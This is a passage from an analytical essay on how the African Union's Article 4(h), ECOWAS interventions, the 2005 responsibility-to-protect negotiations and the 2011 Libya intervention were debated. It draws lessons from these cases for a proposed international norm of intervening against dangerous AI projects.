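According to Wilén and Williams, the Union had invoked Article 4(h) only once before 2015, to support the trial of Chad's former president Hissène Habré for political killings and torture. It declined to use the article over Darfur in 2004 and Libya in 2011, though it recognised that some of the crimes the article lists were taking place. The first real test came in Burundi, where a civil war had begun in 1993. A 2000 peace agreement, which the Union helped to guarantee, limited presidents to two terms,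 but President Pierre Nkurunziza ran for a third in 2015. Protests, a failed coup and repression followed. The Union sent envoys and a few human rights observers, then imposed targeted sanctions in October. On 11 December gunmen attacked three military posts. Security forces pursued them into nearby neighbourhoods and executed young men. By the government's own count, at least 87 people died.

Six days later, ambassadors on the Peace and Security Council approved a force of up to 5,000 soldiers and police to protect civilians and support peace talks. They gave Burundi 96 hours to accept the force, according to their *Communiqué* (African Union, 2015). If Burundi refused, they would recommend that the Assembly intervene under Article 4(h). They also asked the UN Security Council for money and a resolution under Chapter VII, so in this case they did not rely on approval after the fact.

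The Global Observatory's *The African Union's Coercive Diplomacy in Burundi* (2015) pointed out that the ambassadors never stated which of the three crimes they had found. They wrote instead of "a real risk of the situation degenerating into widespread violence", so their case rested on a forecast, as the case for stopping an AI project would.

The threat began to weaken within two days. On 19 December Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, who headed the Union's secretariat, wrote to the UN that her staff were planning on the assumption that Burundi would consent. Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, forwarded her message in *Letter dated 24 December 2015 from the Secretary-General* (Ban, 2015). Burundi's parliament unanimously rejected the force, and Nkurunziza promised that every Burundian would fight it. The government also pointed out that Burundi supplied peacekeepers. About 5,000 of its soldiers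 were in the Union's mission in Somalia, and the Union could not easily do without them.

It was unclear which countries would have sent troops to Burundi. Rwanda had troops nearby, but Burundi accused it of training rebels, which made a Rwandan contingent politically impossible. Uganda and Kenya together already had more than 10,000 soldiers in Somalia. Tanzania's foreign minister, Augustine Mahiga, publicly opposed the deployment.

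Dersso (2016), a legal scholar, reconstructed the January summit in Addis Ababa from his own notes of the debates. On 28 January, members re-elected Burundi to the Peace and Security Council with 38 votes. Dersso cautiously takes this as a sign that many doubted how serious the crisis was. The vote is weak evidence of that, because Burundi was one of two uncontested candidates from Central Africa.

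The Council met the next day at the level of heads of state, though most sent ministers or ambassadors. Yahya Jammeh of The Gambia called the crisis an internal matter and vowed to fight a forced deployment "tooth and nail". Equatorial Guinea's president, Teodoro Obiang, who chaired the meeting, thought the situation was calming down. Mahiga feared that troops would wreck the peace talks and cause a new wave of refugees. Chad and South Africa wanted to remove the references to military intervention. Most members were silent, and no government argued for the force. The Council decided not to send it, calling it "premature" in its *Communiqué* (African Union, 2016).

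The Assembly discussed Burundi at its own meeting that weekend, with Burundi's delegation present, but never voted on Article 4(h). Chad's president Idriss Déby, the new chairman, told the delegation that it represented a sovereign country, "but you cannot tell us that everything is ok". The leaders agreed to send five heads of state to Burundi for talks. Ibrahima Fall, the Union's envoy to the region, told French radio that deploying without consent was "unimaginable" and that nobody had ever intended it (quoted in *African Union buckles as Burundi force blocked by government refusal*). In a statement that Shingiro sent to the UN, Burundi's government praised the summit's wisdom and warned that other African states would be the next targets.

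Wilén and Williams attribute the retreat to Burundi's skilful diplomacy and to several autocrats' fear of a precedent that might be applied to them. Dersso considers the second explanation incomplete. He argues that the Union's officials never made a convincing case that the listed crimes were happening or imminent, and that governments could reasonably think mediation had not been exhausted. Obiang told the Assembly that he wanted clear evidence of genocide or civil war before sending troops. Violence had also fallen since December. The threat of intervention, which had helped to push Uganda into opening peace talks, may have contributed to that fall and so removed the grounds for sending troops.

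Both accounts are plausible, and the debate can't show which is right, because a president who feared the precedent had good reason to talk about the evidence instead. The evidence grew stronger in September 2017, when a UN commission of inquiry found reasonable grounds to believe that Burundian officials had committed crimes against humanity since April 2015. An invasion in early 2016 might still have been a mistake, because fighting Burundi's army might have restarted the civil war.

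### The Gambia and Niger

ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, formally has broader powers than the African Union. A 1999 protocol allows its leaders to intervene over massive human rights violations or the overthrow of an elected government, among other grounds. In December 2016 President Yahya Jammeh lost The Gambia's election to Adama Barrow, conceded defeat, and then changed his mind. ECOWAS governments recognised Barrow and massed troops, most of them Senegalese, on the border. On 19 January 2017 Barrow took the oath of office at the Gambian embassy in Senegal and asked for help. The UN Security Council backed ECOWAS that day, but called for political means first and did not authorise force. The troops crossed the border anyway, and within two days Jammeh had flown into exile.

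Few governments objected, and the African Union endorsed the operation. Conditions were unusually good because the intervening states had an election result and an invitation from the winner, and faced a small army. The Union had supported a similar operation in the Comoros in 2008, when Tanzanian and Sudanese troops helped the national government remove the ruler of the island of Anjouan, who had held an illegal election to stay in power.

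The same bloc, ECOWAS, backed down in Niger. In July 2023 the presidential guard detained the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. ECOWAS imposed severe sanctions, gave the officers a week to restore him or face possible force, and then activated its standby troops. The military governments of Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war against them. Nigeria would have had to supply much of the force, and its Senate urged Nigeria's president to find another way. The African Union suspended Niger but did not endorse an intervention. Many people in Niger's capital rallied behind the soldiers, who portrayed ECOWAS as a tool of France, the former colonial power. A regional body evidently loses much of its advantage when people believe an outside power is directing it.

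ECOWAS lifted most of the sanctions in February 2024, and Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso left the bloc in January 2025. When ECOWAS sent troops to Benin after a failed coup in December 2025, it did so at the government's request.

### Why governments accepted the rule and seldom use it

Article 4(h) was probably acceptable mainly because it was the region's own rule. Africans wrote it, Africans would decide when to use it, and it gives outside powers no rights. The governments that adopted it wanted nearly every other ground for intervention banned in 2005, so they were plainly not endorsing intervention in general. The rule also treats members alike, since each is a possible target, each has one vote, and none has a status like that of the UN Security Council's five permanent members.

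Limiting the right to named crimes also helped members accept it. By 1998, when governments adopted the statute of the International Criminal Court, international lawyers had largely agreed on what counts as genocide, a war crime or a crime against humanity, and no government claims a right to commit them. The vaguer trigger adopted in 2003 has too few ratifications to take effect, though members are slow to ratify many of the Union's treaties.

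Burundi consented to the right to intervene when it adopted the Act, but in 2016 its government argued that no force could enter unless it consented again. In practice the other leaders went along with this, though the Act does not require a second consent.

The features that made the rule acceptable also make it hard to use. A president who votes to intervene in a neighbouring country helps to set a precedent for intervention in his own. The Peace and Security Council must also recommend intervention, two-thirds of the Assembly may have to agree, the UN Security Council should authorise it, and someone must then provide soldiers and money. Tladi (2022) quotes the scholar Tiyanjana Maluwa's description of Article 4(h) as the most consequential recent African contribution to international law, but notes that the Union had not yet used it.

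African leaders can usually try to stop a war by sending a mission at the host government's invitation, which is easier than intervening against its will. The Union has led, authorised or endorsed more than a dozen peace operations since 2003, and by Wilén and Williams's count only the ones in the Comoros and The Gambia involved threatening or using force against a sitting regime. An AI intervention norm is meant for cases where the government refuses to cooperate, so an invited mission would not help.

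## How the responsibility to protect was negotiated, 2001 to 2005

African governments wrote Article 4(h) for themselves and kept control over its use. Five years later, at a UN summit in September 2005, governments from every region accepted the responsibility to protect (R2P), a global commitment about the same kinds of crime. Many of them had long opposed foreign intervention and agreed only after four years of redrafting. The drafts show which safeguards developing countries obtained and which ones the great powers refused.

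### The "right" that developing countries rejected

In the late 1980s the French doctor and politician Bernard Kouchner began promoting a *droit d'ingérence*, a right to interfere in another country to relieve suffering. Diplomats came to call it the "right of humanitarian intervention". NATO appeared to exercise it in 1999, when it bombed Yugoslavia, without the Security Council's authorisation, to protect the Albanians of Kosovo. At a summit in Havana in April 2000, the leaders of the Group of 77 rejected this "so-called" right and said it had no basis in the UN Charter.

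Thakur (2024), in *Reflections on R2P as a New Normative Settling Point*, blames the colonial past for the hostility to humanitarian intervention. Yet developing countries had themselves fought wars that others later called humanitarian. Thakur's examples include India's in East Pakistan in 1971, Vietnam's in Cambodia in 1978, and Tanzania's in Uganda. All three governments justified their wars mainly as self-defence, so none was asking the world to accept a new right.

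UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan challenged the General Assembly on this in 1999 and 2000. If humanitarian intervention was unacceptable, he asked, "how should we respond to a Rwanda, to a Srebrenica"? In 1995, Bosnian Serb forces had killed thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica, which the UN had declared a safe area.

### Twelve commissioners and a new phrase

Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, responded by setting up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS) in September 2000. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, and Mohamed Sahnoun, an Algerian diplomat, co-chaired it. Five of the twelve commissioners came from developing countries: Sahnoun, Thakur, the former Philippine president Fidel Ramos, the Guatemalan politician Eduardo Stein, and Cyril Ramaphosa, who later became president of South Africa. The commissioners held round tables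 in a dozen cities, including Beijing, Cairo, Maputo, New Delhi and Santiago, and heard from more than 200 people.

Evans (2026), in *The Birth of R2P*, recalls suggesting the phrase "the responsibility to protect" at the first meeting. He wanted to avoid the "right to intervene", which described intervention from the intervener's side. His colleagues thought it presumptuous to choose a title before discussing the contents. The idea behind the phrase owed a good deal to the Sudanese diplomat Francis Deng, who had written about sovereignty as a responsibility.

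ICISS's *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001) gave each state the primary duty to protect its own people. If a state was "unwilling or unable" to stop serious harm, non-intervention would yield to an international responsibility to prevent the harm, react to it and help rebuild afterwards. Reaction could include sanctions, prosecution and, in extreme cases, force.

The commissioners set a high threshold for force. There had to be large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing, "actual or apprehended", so outsiders would not have to wait until the killing began. Four further conditions applied:

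- The main purpose must be to halt or avert human suffering.
- Force must be the last resort, after the interveners have explored every peaceful option.
- The operation must be the minimum necessary to protect people.
- It must have a reasonable chance of success, and its consequences must not be worse than those of doing nothing.

Who could authorise an intervention was a harder question. The commissioners wanted states to ask the Security Council first in every case. They asked the five permanent members not to veto an intervention that had majority support unless their own vital interests were at stake. If the Council still refused or delayed, the General Assembly could consider the matter under "Uniting for Peace", or a regional organisation could act in its own area and seek approval later. African governments would make a similar proposal about regional organisations in 2005.

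Lee Hamilton, a former US congressman, held out until the last hour of the last meeting over whether a coalition could lawfully bypass the Council if those routes failed too. He and Evans settled the wording in a private room. The commissioners did not endorse unauthorised force, but they warned the Council that if it failed to act, concerned states "may not rule out other means" and the UN's credibility could suffer. Evans now thinks they should have compared such states to a driver who runs a red light because his wife is giving birth in the back seat. On that view, other governments could forgive an intervention without recognising a right to intervene.

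The commissioners endorsed the report unanimously, but some had wanted a wider threshold for force and others a narrower one. They also disagreed about how much freedom states should have to act outside the Council. The supplementary volume to ICISS's *The Responsibility to Protect* records that they agreed on the text and then met again in late September 2001 to adjust it after the attacks on New York and Washington.

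### Into the UN

The commission published its report that December, when governments were preoccupied with terrorism. The 2003 invasion of Iraq then made any talk of intervention more suspect. Drawing on interviews with negotiators, Pollentine found in the doctoral thesis *Constructing the Responsibility to Protect* (2012) that R2P made little headway in the General Assembly in these years. After Iraq, Canada had to change how it presented the idea, because other governments feared R2P would lead to more interventions.

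The panel that Annan appointed after the Iraq war, which rejected unilateral preventive force, kept R2P under discussion. Anand Panyarachun, a former prime minister of Thailand, chaired it, and its sixteen members included Evans, the former OAU head Salim Salim and the Indian general Satish Nambiar. The United Nations' *A more secure world* (2004), the panel's report, endorsed an "emerging norm" of collective responsibility to protect, which the Security Council could exercise by authorising force as a last resort. The report repeated the appeal for restraint in using the veto, this time for genocide and large-scale human rights abuses, but no longer offered a way round a blocked Council.

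The panel proposed five criteria for force that closely resembled the commission's. It wanted the Council to apply them whenever it considered using force, including preventive force against a state that endangered others. Before approving preventive force, the Council was to ask whether there was "credible evidence of the reality of the threat", meaning evidence of both capability and specific intent. Article XII of the MIRI drafts also relies on "credible evidence", but it lets the state that wants to strike judge that evidence. The article could not use the panel's test unchanged, because a laboratory that might lose control of its own system has no harmful intent.

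China's member, the former foreign minister Qian Qichen, could probably have stopped the panel from endorsing R2P. Evans remembers anxious Chinese officials touching Qian's sleeve during the discussions, but Qian said nothing, and the other members took his silence as assent. Evans is still not quite sure whether Qian had decided to agree or was not paying attention. He credits Qian's prestige in Beijing for China's relaxed attitude at the summit. Pollentine's explanation is that China could accept R2P because the text left the Council's powers, and so China's veto, unchanged.

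In March 2005 Annan put R2P into *In Larger Freedom*, his own proposals for the summit. He moved it from the chapter on force to the one on human rights and the rule of law, partly hoping to separate it from humanitarian intervention. If a state was unable or unwilling to protect its people from genocide, ethnic cleansing or crimes against humanity, he wrote, "the responsibility shifts to the international community". He kept the criteria for force as principles for the Council to adopt, but left out the appeal about the veto.

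### The bargaining of 2005

The summit document covered almost everything the UN did, from development aid to a new Human Rights Council, and all 191 members had to accept it by consensus. Jean Ping of Gabon, the president of the General Assembly, issued a series of drafts from June onwards. In Pollentine's account, the size of the agenda helped R2P a great deal. Governments that disliked R2P were often busy with issues they cared about more, and once Annan had proposed it, removing it altogether was difficult.

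The early reaction was poor. *Sovereignty, Choice, and the Responsibility to Protect* (Luck 2009) quotes Egypt's ambassador as saying in April that R2P "would allow the strong to judge the weak". In June the Non-Aligned Movement said R2P resembled humanitarian intervention and wanted a study of what it would mean for sovereignty. Pollentine lists Algeria, Belarus, Cuba, India, Iran, Jamaica, Pakistan and Venezuela among the other opponents. Russia also disliked the idea. Evans remembers Russia joining a "fierce rearguard action", but the officials Pollentine interviewed did not think Russia or China ever seriously threatened to remove R2P from the document.

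Evans mainly credits the sub-Saharan African governments, led by South Africa, with overcoming this resistance. They told other developing countries that indifference to mass atrocities was a worse sin than intervention. South Africa's ambassador, Dumisani Kumalo, reminded his African colleagues that the lives at stake were African. Canada's ambassador, Allan Rock, recalled Kumalo's point as being that nobody was going to find blood on the streets of Toronto. Rwanda also lobbied, and its history made its case hard to dispute. Article 4(h) helped too, since African governments had already accepted a similar rule among themselves. Egypt and Sudan had signed the act that contained it, which made their objections awkward.

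Pollentine, who is more reserved, found that Canada and the European Union led the campaign and that African support was real but qualified. African governments wanted the text to mention regional organisations. Some hoped this would help Africa act for itself, while others saw it as protection against an overactive Security Council. China and Russia supported this clause because it would add another obstacle to any intervention.

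Latin American governments were divided over the responsibility to protect. *Implementing the Responsibility to Protect* (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, 2009) lists Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Mexico and Panama among its strongest advocates in 2005, and notes that some of its staunchest opponents also came from the region. Evans rightly considers the support historically significant, because Latin American governments had defended non-intervention for generations. Argentina, Chile and Guatemala had all fairly recently been ruled by governments that murdered their own citizens, which probably made limits on sovereignty easier to accept.

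Pakistan, one of the sceptical governments, helped to shape the compromise. According to Luck, Ping later credited the breakthrough to a suggestion by Pakistan's ambassador to tie R2P to specific crimes. Annan had already named three, but sceptics may have found a closed list more reassuring when it came from a fellow sceptic. The final text added war crimes and limited the list to four. As with Article 4(h), the list included only acts that no government would admit to wanting to commit.

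The United States had different concerns about Ping's August draft, which used the word "obligation" for peaceful measures, referred to a "shared responsibility" to take collective action, and called on the permanent members to refrain from using the veto in cases of atrocity. On 17 August the new American ambassador, John Bolton, circulated about 700 amendments to the summit document. In a separate letter on R2P on 30 August, he wrote that the responsibility of outsiders was "not of the same character" as that of the state concerned. In his view, no state or UN body had a legal obligation to intervene, and the UN's response should depend on the circumstances. He also wanted to leave open the possibility of action without the Council.

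Pollentine found that the final text closely resembled Bolton's letter. It dropped the obligation, the shared responsibility and the appeal about the veto. *Whither the Responsibility to Protect* (Bellamy 2006) notes that the permanent members rejected India's own proposal that they promise not to veto R2P measures. The final text also dropped the criteria for force. By Bellamy's account, China and Russia opposed any change to the rules on force, and the criteria would also have limited the freedom to decide that the United States was guarding.

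Bellamy and Pollentine disagree about how much damage Bolton did. Bellamy argued in a later book that the amendments destroyed a consensus and let other opponents reopen the text. Pollentine thinks there was no consensus to destroy. Ping's negotiators had called the August draft a work in progress, and on 22 August British diplomats reported to London that "real negotiations among key players start now". Many developing countries already resented the talks because they seemed to favour a well-connected, mostly Western group. After Bolton's amendments, Ping moved to line-by-line bargaining among about thirty ambassadors, and governments with doubts could finally insist on precise wording. Pollentine has the better evidence, although most of the interviewees he names were Western diplomats or UN officials.

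India resisted almost to the end, objecting first to the concept's name and then to its inclusion at all. Canada's prime minister, Paul Martin, lobbied Indian leaders personally. On 13 September, the day before the summit opened, much of the text was still in brackets, which mark disputed wording. Annan and Ping presented the ambassadors with a clean version to accept or reject as a whole, and India accepted it. This was weaker consent than a vote in favour, and it fits the "cautious go-ahead" that India's ambassador described four years later.

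The clean version of the 2005 World Summit outcome document no longer had a section on disarmament and non-proliferation, because governments could not agree on one. They could agree on protecting people from genocide but not on dangerous weapons, which are the closer parallel to dangerous AI.

### What the summit agreed

The commitment appears mainly in paragraphs 138 and 139 of the UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005). Paragraph 138 begins, "Each individual State has the responsibility to protect its populations" from the four crimes, and the governments accept that responsibility without conditions. Under paragraph 139, outsiders have a responsibility to use "diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means". For anything stronger, the governments say only that they are "prepared to take collective action", through the Security Council and "on a case-by-case basis",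 if peaceful means are inadequate and national authorities are "manifestly failing" to protect their people.

| | ICISS, 2001 | Annan's panel, 2004 | Annan, March 2005 | Summit, September 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing | Genocide, other large-scale killing, ethnic cleansing, serious breaches of humanitarian law | Genocide, ethnic cleansing, crimes against humanity | The same three crimes and war crimes |
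| **Failure of the state** | "Unwilling or unable" | "Powerless or unwilling" | "Unable or unwilling" | "Manifestly failing" |
| **Criteria for force** | A threshold and four conditions | Five criteria | Five principles for the Council to adopt | None |
| **Veto** | No veto unless vital interests are at stake | No veto in cases of genocide or large-scale abuse | No proposal | No proposal |
| **Who may approve force** | The Council; failing that, the General Assembly or a regional body might act | The Council | The Council | The Council |

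Developing countries had good reason to like several of these changes. Limiting R2P to four crimes excluded looser grounds for intervention, and requiring Council authorisation ruled out anything like Kosovo under the name of R2P. "Manifestly failing" set a higher bar than "unwilling or unable", the phrase that some governments use to justify strikes on armed groups abroad, and it refers to a failure that is already happening. The commission had also accepted "apprehended" loss of life as a ground, which would have allowed force on the basis of a forecast. The 2005 text dropped that ground, and an AI intervention norm would need to restore it.

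The phrase "case-by-case" suited nearly everyone. The United States kept its freedom to stay out of a crisis, and governments that feared intervention could be sure that no crime would trigger it automatically. The proposed limits on the Council itself failed. They would have required permanent members to justify their use of force or their vetoes, and each of the five had the power to refuse.

### Did the agreement cost R2P its meaning?

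Bellamy traces the consensus on R2P to four sources: pressure from the commission's supporters, the backing of Annan and his panel, the African Union's emerging position, and the US position. He argues that each also changed what R2P meant. Many states could sign the resulting doctrine, but it did little to prevent another Kosovo, where the Council was deadlocked, or another Rwanda, where nobody wanted to act. He feared it might even make agreement harder in future cases.

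Evans, who helped to invent R2P and writes as a participant, rejects the charge. He admits that the summit dropped the criteria for force and calls the drafting a "dog's breakfast", but he maintains that all the really critical themes survived. That is true of the general idea that sovereignty carries duties and that atrocities inside a country concern outsiders. It is less true of force, because by Evans's own account the commission had made the legitimacy of any intervention depend on the criteria that the summit dropped.

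Pollentine calls the result more cosmetic than transformational. He mostly agrees with Bellamy about this but explains it differently. In his account, supporters won over cautious governments by assuring them that R2P created no new obligations and changed nothing in the Charter. If that is why the governments agreed, their consent is weak evidence of whether they would accept a rule that did change their obligations or the Charter. An AI intervention norm would have to make such a change, at least in the form MIRI proposes.

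Luck, who was the UN's special adviser on R2P when he wrote, suggests that no one could have expected more from a gathering of sovereign states. His main argument is that the talks did not simply set the North against the South. Smaller and formerly colonised states worried about their territory, and powerful states, above all the United States, worried about losing control of their own decisions. The record of the talks supports him. Rwanda and Chile worked alongside Canada, Belarus and Russia shared Egypt's doubts, and the permanent members refused India's proposal on the veto. Proponents of an AI norm therefore have to persuade both groups, and the leading AI powers might be as hard to bind as the countries that fear being attacked by them.

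### The debate of 2009

The summit had asked the General Assembly to keep considering R2P, and the Assembly held its first debate on it in July 2009. The new Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, had arranged the 2005 text under three "pillars" that Luck had devised. The first is each state's duty to protect its own population, and the second is the duty of other states to help it do so. The third is a "timely and decisive" collective response when a state manifestly fails, which can range from mediation and sanctions to force that the Security Council authorises.

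The Assembly's president, Miguel d'Escoto Brockmann of Nicaragua, tried to reopen the question. In a concept note in the UN General Assembly's *Consideration by the General Assembly on the Responsibility to Protect* (2009), his office counted at least four qualifiers in paragraph 139 and concluded that no binding commitment existed. It also warned against turning R2P into a "jemmy in the door of national sovereignty". D'Escoto asked the delegates whether the rules would apply equally to all states or only to the weak.

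Few governments fully agreed with him. According to the Global Centre, 94 speakers represented 180 states, and only Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan and Venezuela tried to undo what the summit had agreed. More than 50 statements endorsed the three pillars, and nobody disputed the first two. Algeria, an opponent in 2005, now acknowledged a moral obligation to protect populations. India and Brazil accepted that coercion might be necessary, though only in exceptional cases, and Indonesia supported all three pillars. Every African state belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, but only four explicitly associated themselves with its more guarded statement.

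The Global Centre exists to promote R2P and its summary is correspondingly positive, but by its own count only 27 states specifically affirmed an obligation to take coercive measures under the third pillar. In the record of the UN General Assembly's *98th plenary meeting* (2009), Pakistan's ambassador calls the third pillar "the right of intervention" under a new name. The fifteen members of the Caribbean Community accepted force as a last resort but called Security Council reform an important precondition. In the United Nations' *Delegates Weigh Legal Merits of Responsibility to Protect Concept*, the delegate of Sudan, whose president was wanted by the International Criminal Court over Darfur, compares giving the Council this task to asking a wolf to adopt a lamb.

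Many delegates wanted to restore what the negotiators had removed. More than 35 states urged the permanent members not to use the veto where people faced mass atrocities. Peru, the Philippines, Rwanda and Sierra Leone were among those that wanted principles to guide the use of force. Pakistan and Sri Lanka asked what threshold would trigger it, and Switzerland asked who would decide that a crime was taking place. The commission had answered most of these questions in 2001.

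The most basic disagreement was over consent. Sri Lanka, whose army had ended a long civil war two months earlier amid heavy civilian deaths, rejected any action without the approval of the government concerned. According to the Global Centre, China took the same position but said it was open to further discussion. Unlike Sri Lanka, China had a veto in the Council. If it used that veto whenever a host government objected, the third pillar would apply only to governments that had already agreed to it.

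## Libya, 2011

In March 2011 the Security Council authorised force in Libya. According to *The Impact of the Libya Intervention Debates on Norms of Protection* (Brockmeier et al., 2015), this was the first time the Council had explicitly authorised force against a functioning state to prevent imminent atrocities. No developing country voted against the resolution. Within months, some that had voted for it or abstained accused the intervening states of using it to overthrow the Libyan government.

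### Two resolutions in three weeks

Muammar Gaddafi had ruled Libya for four decades when protests began in Benghazi in mid-February 2011. His security forces fired on demonstrators, some protesters took up arms, and a civil war began. On 25 February Ban Ki-moon told the Security Council that more than 1,000 people had reportedly died, though he said he had no conclusive proof. Libya's own representative at the UN begged the Council to act.

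The next day the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1970. It reminded Libya of its responsibility to protect its population, imposed an arms embargo, froze the Gaddafi family's assets and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. The United Nations' *Repertoire of the Practice of the Security Council, 2010-2011* records some members' doubts. India, which has not joined the Court, would have preferred "a more calibrated approach". China's ambassador said he had voted in favour partly because of the views of Arab and African countries.

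Libya belonged to both the African Union and the Arab League, which gave opposite advice about intervention. On 10 March the Union's Peace and Security Council rejected "any foreign military intervention, whatever its form". Its road map called instead for a ceasefire, humanitarian aid, protection for foreign workers and political reform, and it decided to send a committee of five heads of state to negotiate. Two days later the Arab League asked the UN Security Council to impose a no-fly zone and create safe areas for civilians. Gaddafi had quarrelled with many Arab rulers but had helped to found and fund the African Union, which probably explains some of the difference.

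The rebels held about half of Libya's populated areas on 5 March, but little more than a week later they had lost almost everything except Benghazi. Gaddafi promised the city's residents "no mercy and no pity". At a 55-minute Council meeting on 17 March, the French foreign minister, Alain Juppé, presented a second resolution, drafted with Britain and the United States, and warned that there might be only hours left.

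Resolution 1973 passed by ten votes to none, with five abstentions. It demanded a ceasefire, banned flights over Libya and authorised UN members to use "all necessary measures" to defend civilians and the places where they lived against attack. It ruled out a foreign occupation force of any kind. States that used force had to notify the UN Secretary-General beforehand and report what they did, and he had to report to the Security Council within a week and then monthly. The resolution appointed its panel of sanctions experts for one year but set no end date for the use of force.

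Eight of the fifteen Security Council members were developing countries. Seven of them explained their votes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya, Authorizing ‘All Necessary Measures’* (2011).

| Member | Vote | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lebanon | For | The Arab League had asked for protection, and the resolution would not lead to the occupation of "even an inch" of Libya |
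| Colombia | For | The purpose was essentially humanitarian, and Libya's government had failed to protect its people |
| Nigeria | For | Civilians, including many Nigerians, were in danger; the resolution excluded occupation and supported a political solution |
| South Africa | For | The Council had to answer the Libyan people's call, but any solution must preserve Libya's unity and the African Union's mission should go ahead |
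| Gabon | For | None given |
| Brazil | Abstained | The measures went beyond the Arab League's request and might harm the people they were supposed to protect |
| India | Abstained | The Council had little clear information and did not know who would enforce the measures |
| China | Abstained | Governments had not exhausted peaceful means or answered China's questions, but China would not block what Arab and African states wanted |

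The resolution needed nine votes, and it would have failed even without a veto if any two of the five developing countries that voted for it had abstained. China's reference to African wishes is a little odd, since the African Union had rejected military intervention a week earlier, although all three African members of the Council then voted for the resolution.

The abstainers had several reasons not to vote against the resolution. The Hindu reported that American officials telephoned the Indian mission to ask for a vote in favour, but India abstained. Bachman (2015) argues in *R2P's "Ulterior Motive Exemption" and the Failure to Protect in Libya* that abstaining was the least risky course, because any government that voted no would have shared the blame for any massacre in Benghazi. Garwood-Gowers (2012) attributes China's decision to abstain to unusual circumstances in *China and the ‘Responsibility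 to Protect’*, and sees no dramatic change in its attitude to R2P.

Several abstainers complained that they had to vote without enough information. China and Russia had put specific questions to the sponsors and received no answers. Russia wanted to know who would enforce the resolution, how, and within what limits. India's envoy said that "we never got answers to very basic questions", as quoted by the Indian news site Rediff (2011), and pointed out that the Council had not yet heard from the envoy Ban had just appointed. The sponsors cited urgency, which was a fairly good excuse with Gaddafi's army outside Benghazi. Advocates of an AI intervention norm would probably cite urgency too, since they expect that warning of a dangerous system could come very late.

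### The African Union's peace plan

The committee of African leaders met in Mauritania on 19 March, the day French, American and British forces began their attack. It planned to fly to Libya the next day but did not get the permission it needed under the new flight ban. The African Union's *Report of the Chairperson of the Commission* (2011), which Jean Ping, then head of the Union's secretariat, presented in April, describes what the committee did next.

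The Libyan government accepted the road map on 25 March, and Gaddafi confirmed this in person when the committee reached Tripoli on 10 April. The next day in Benghazi, the rebels' Transitional National Council refused to discuss a ceasefire until Gaddafi and his family gave up power. The mediators replied that Libyans should settle the leadership question in the negotiations. Ten days later, American officials told the Union that a ceasefire should include Gaddafi's departure.

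Bachman counts this as one of three occasions on which NATO rejected a ceasefire. In Ping's account the rebels blocked the plan, although the Western powers clearly shared their precondition. With NATO aircraft overhead and NATO governments calling for Gaddafi to go, the rebels had little reason to compromise. The Libyan government's promises were also doubtful. On 24 March Ban told the Council there was no evidence that Gaddafi had observed the ceasefire he had repeatedly announced. The intervening powers did little to test the plan, though it might well have failed anyway.

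The Union's leaders had to wait until 15 June for a meeting with the Security Council. Mauritania's foreign minister, who spoke for the committee, reaffirmed its full support for both resolutions but deplored the Union's exclusion from a conflict in its own region. Uganda's ambassador, Ruhakana Rugunda, went further, calling an attack on any member of the Union without the Union's express agreement "a dangerous provocation" in the *Ugandan statement during Libya's closed dialogue at UNSC* (Rugunda, 2011). In the Ezulwini Consensus of 2005, African governments had asked for the right to act in their own region before the Council approved. Uganda was now claiming that the Council should not act there without African approval.

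### Protection or regime change

NATO took command of the air campaign on 31 March. By its own figures, it flew about 9,700 strike sorties over seven months and destroyed 5,900 military targets. Rebel forces took Tripoli in August. On 20 October NATO aircraft hit a convoy carrying Gaddafi out of Sirte, his home town, and rebels captured and killed him. A week later the Council voted to end the authorisation at the end of the month.

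Critics charge that NATO accepted a mandate to protect civilians and used it to win a civil war for one side. Its leading members were open about wanting Gaddafi gone. Barack Obama declared on 3 March, two weeks before the vote, that Gaddafi "must leave". On 14 April he, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that "it is impossible to imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power". NATO members also gave the rebels weapons, and Britain, France, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, among others, had special forces on the ground.

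Bachman regards any force beyond the mandate as aggression, and cites the political scientist Alan Kuperman's finding that NATO bombed troops who were retreating or stationed in towns loyal to Gaddafi, where they threatened no civilians. Bachman also points out that the resolution covered every civilian in Libya. NATO put Gaddafi's supporters in greater danger by helping the rebels advance on their towns, and it kept helping the rebels after UN investigators reported in June that both sides had committed war crimes.

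Bachman reports, and rejects, NATO's defence that it could not protect civilians without overthrowing the regime attacking them. The argument has some merit, because an army that withdraws from one town can attack another. Gaddafi's forces were besieging Misrata well into the spring, and even Ping, who opposed the air campaign, cited the city as a tragic example of the suffering. The commission that coined R2P anticipated the problem in 2001. It ruled out regime change as an aim but accepted that disabling a regime's capacity to harm its people might be essential.

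The wording of resolution 1973 also favoured NATO more than its critics admit. "All necessary measures" is very broad, and the paragraph containing it applied "notwithstanding" the arms embargo, which American officials took as permission to arm the rebels. So the arms deliveries were not the clear breach that Bachman alleges. But NATO's argument is weak for the last two months, when the government had lost its capital and its remaining troops were defending Sirte. If any surviving force counts as a threat to civilians, a mandate to protect them lasts until one side has won.

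South Africa, which had voted for the resolution, told the Council in July that its purpose was to protect civilians and "not regime change", and that taking sides set a dangerous precedent. India's ambassador, Hardeep Singh Puri, who had given the cautious speech on R2P in 2009, called NATO the Council's "armed wing". Adams (2014), who directed the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, recalls that diplomats came to see NATO as the rebels' air force.

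The critics could not stop the campaign, because ending the authorisation required a new resolution, which France, Britain or the United States could veto. In September the Council kept the no-fly zone, which disappointed Russia and South Africa because they thought the threat that had justified it was gone. In late October Libya's new government asked for an end to foreign control of its airspace. The Council ended the mandate the next day, but by then the interveners no longer needed it.

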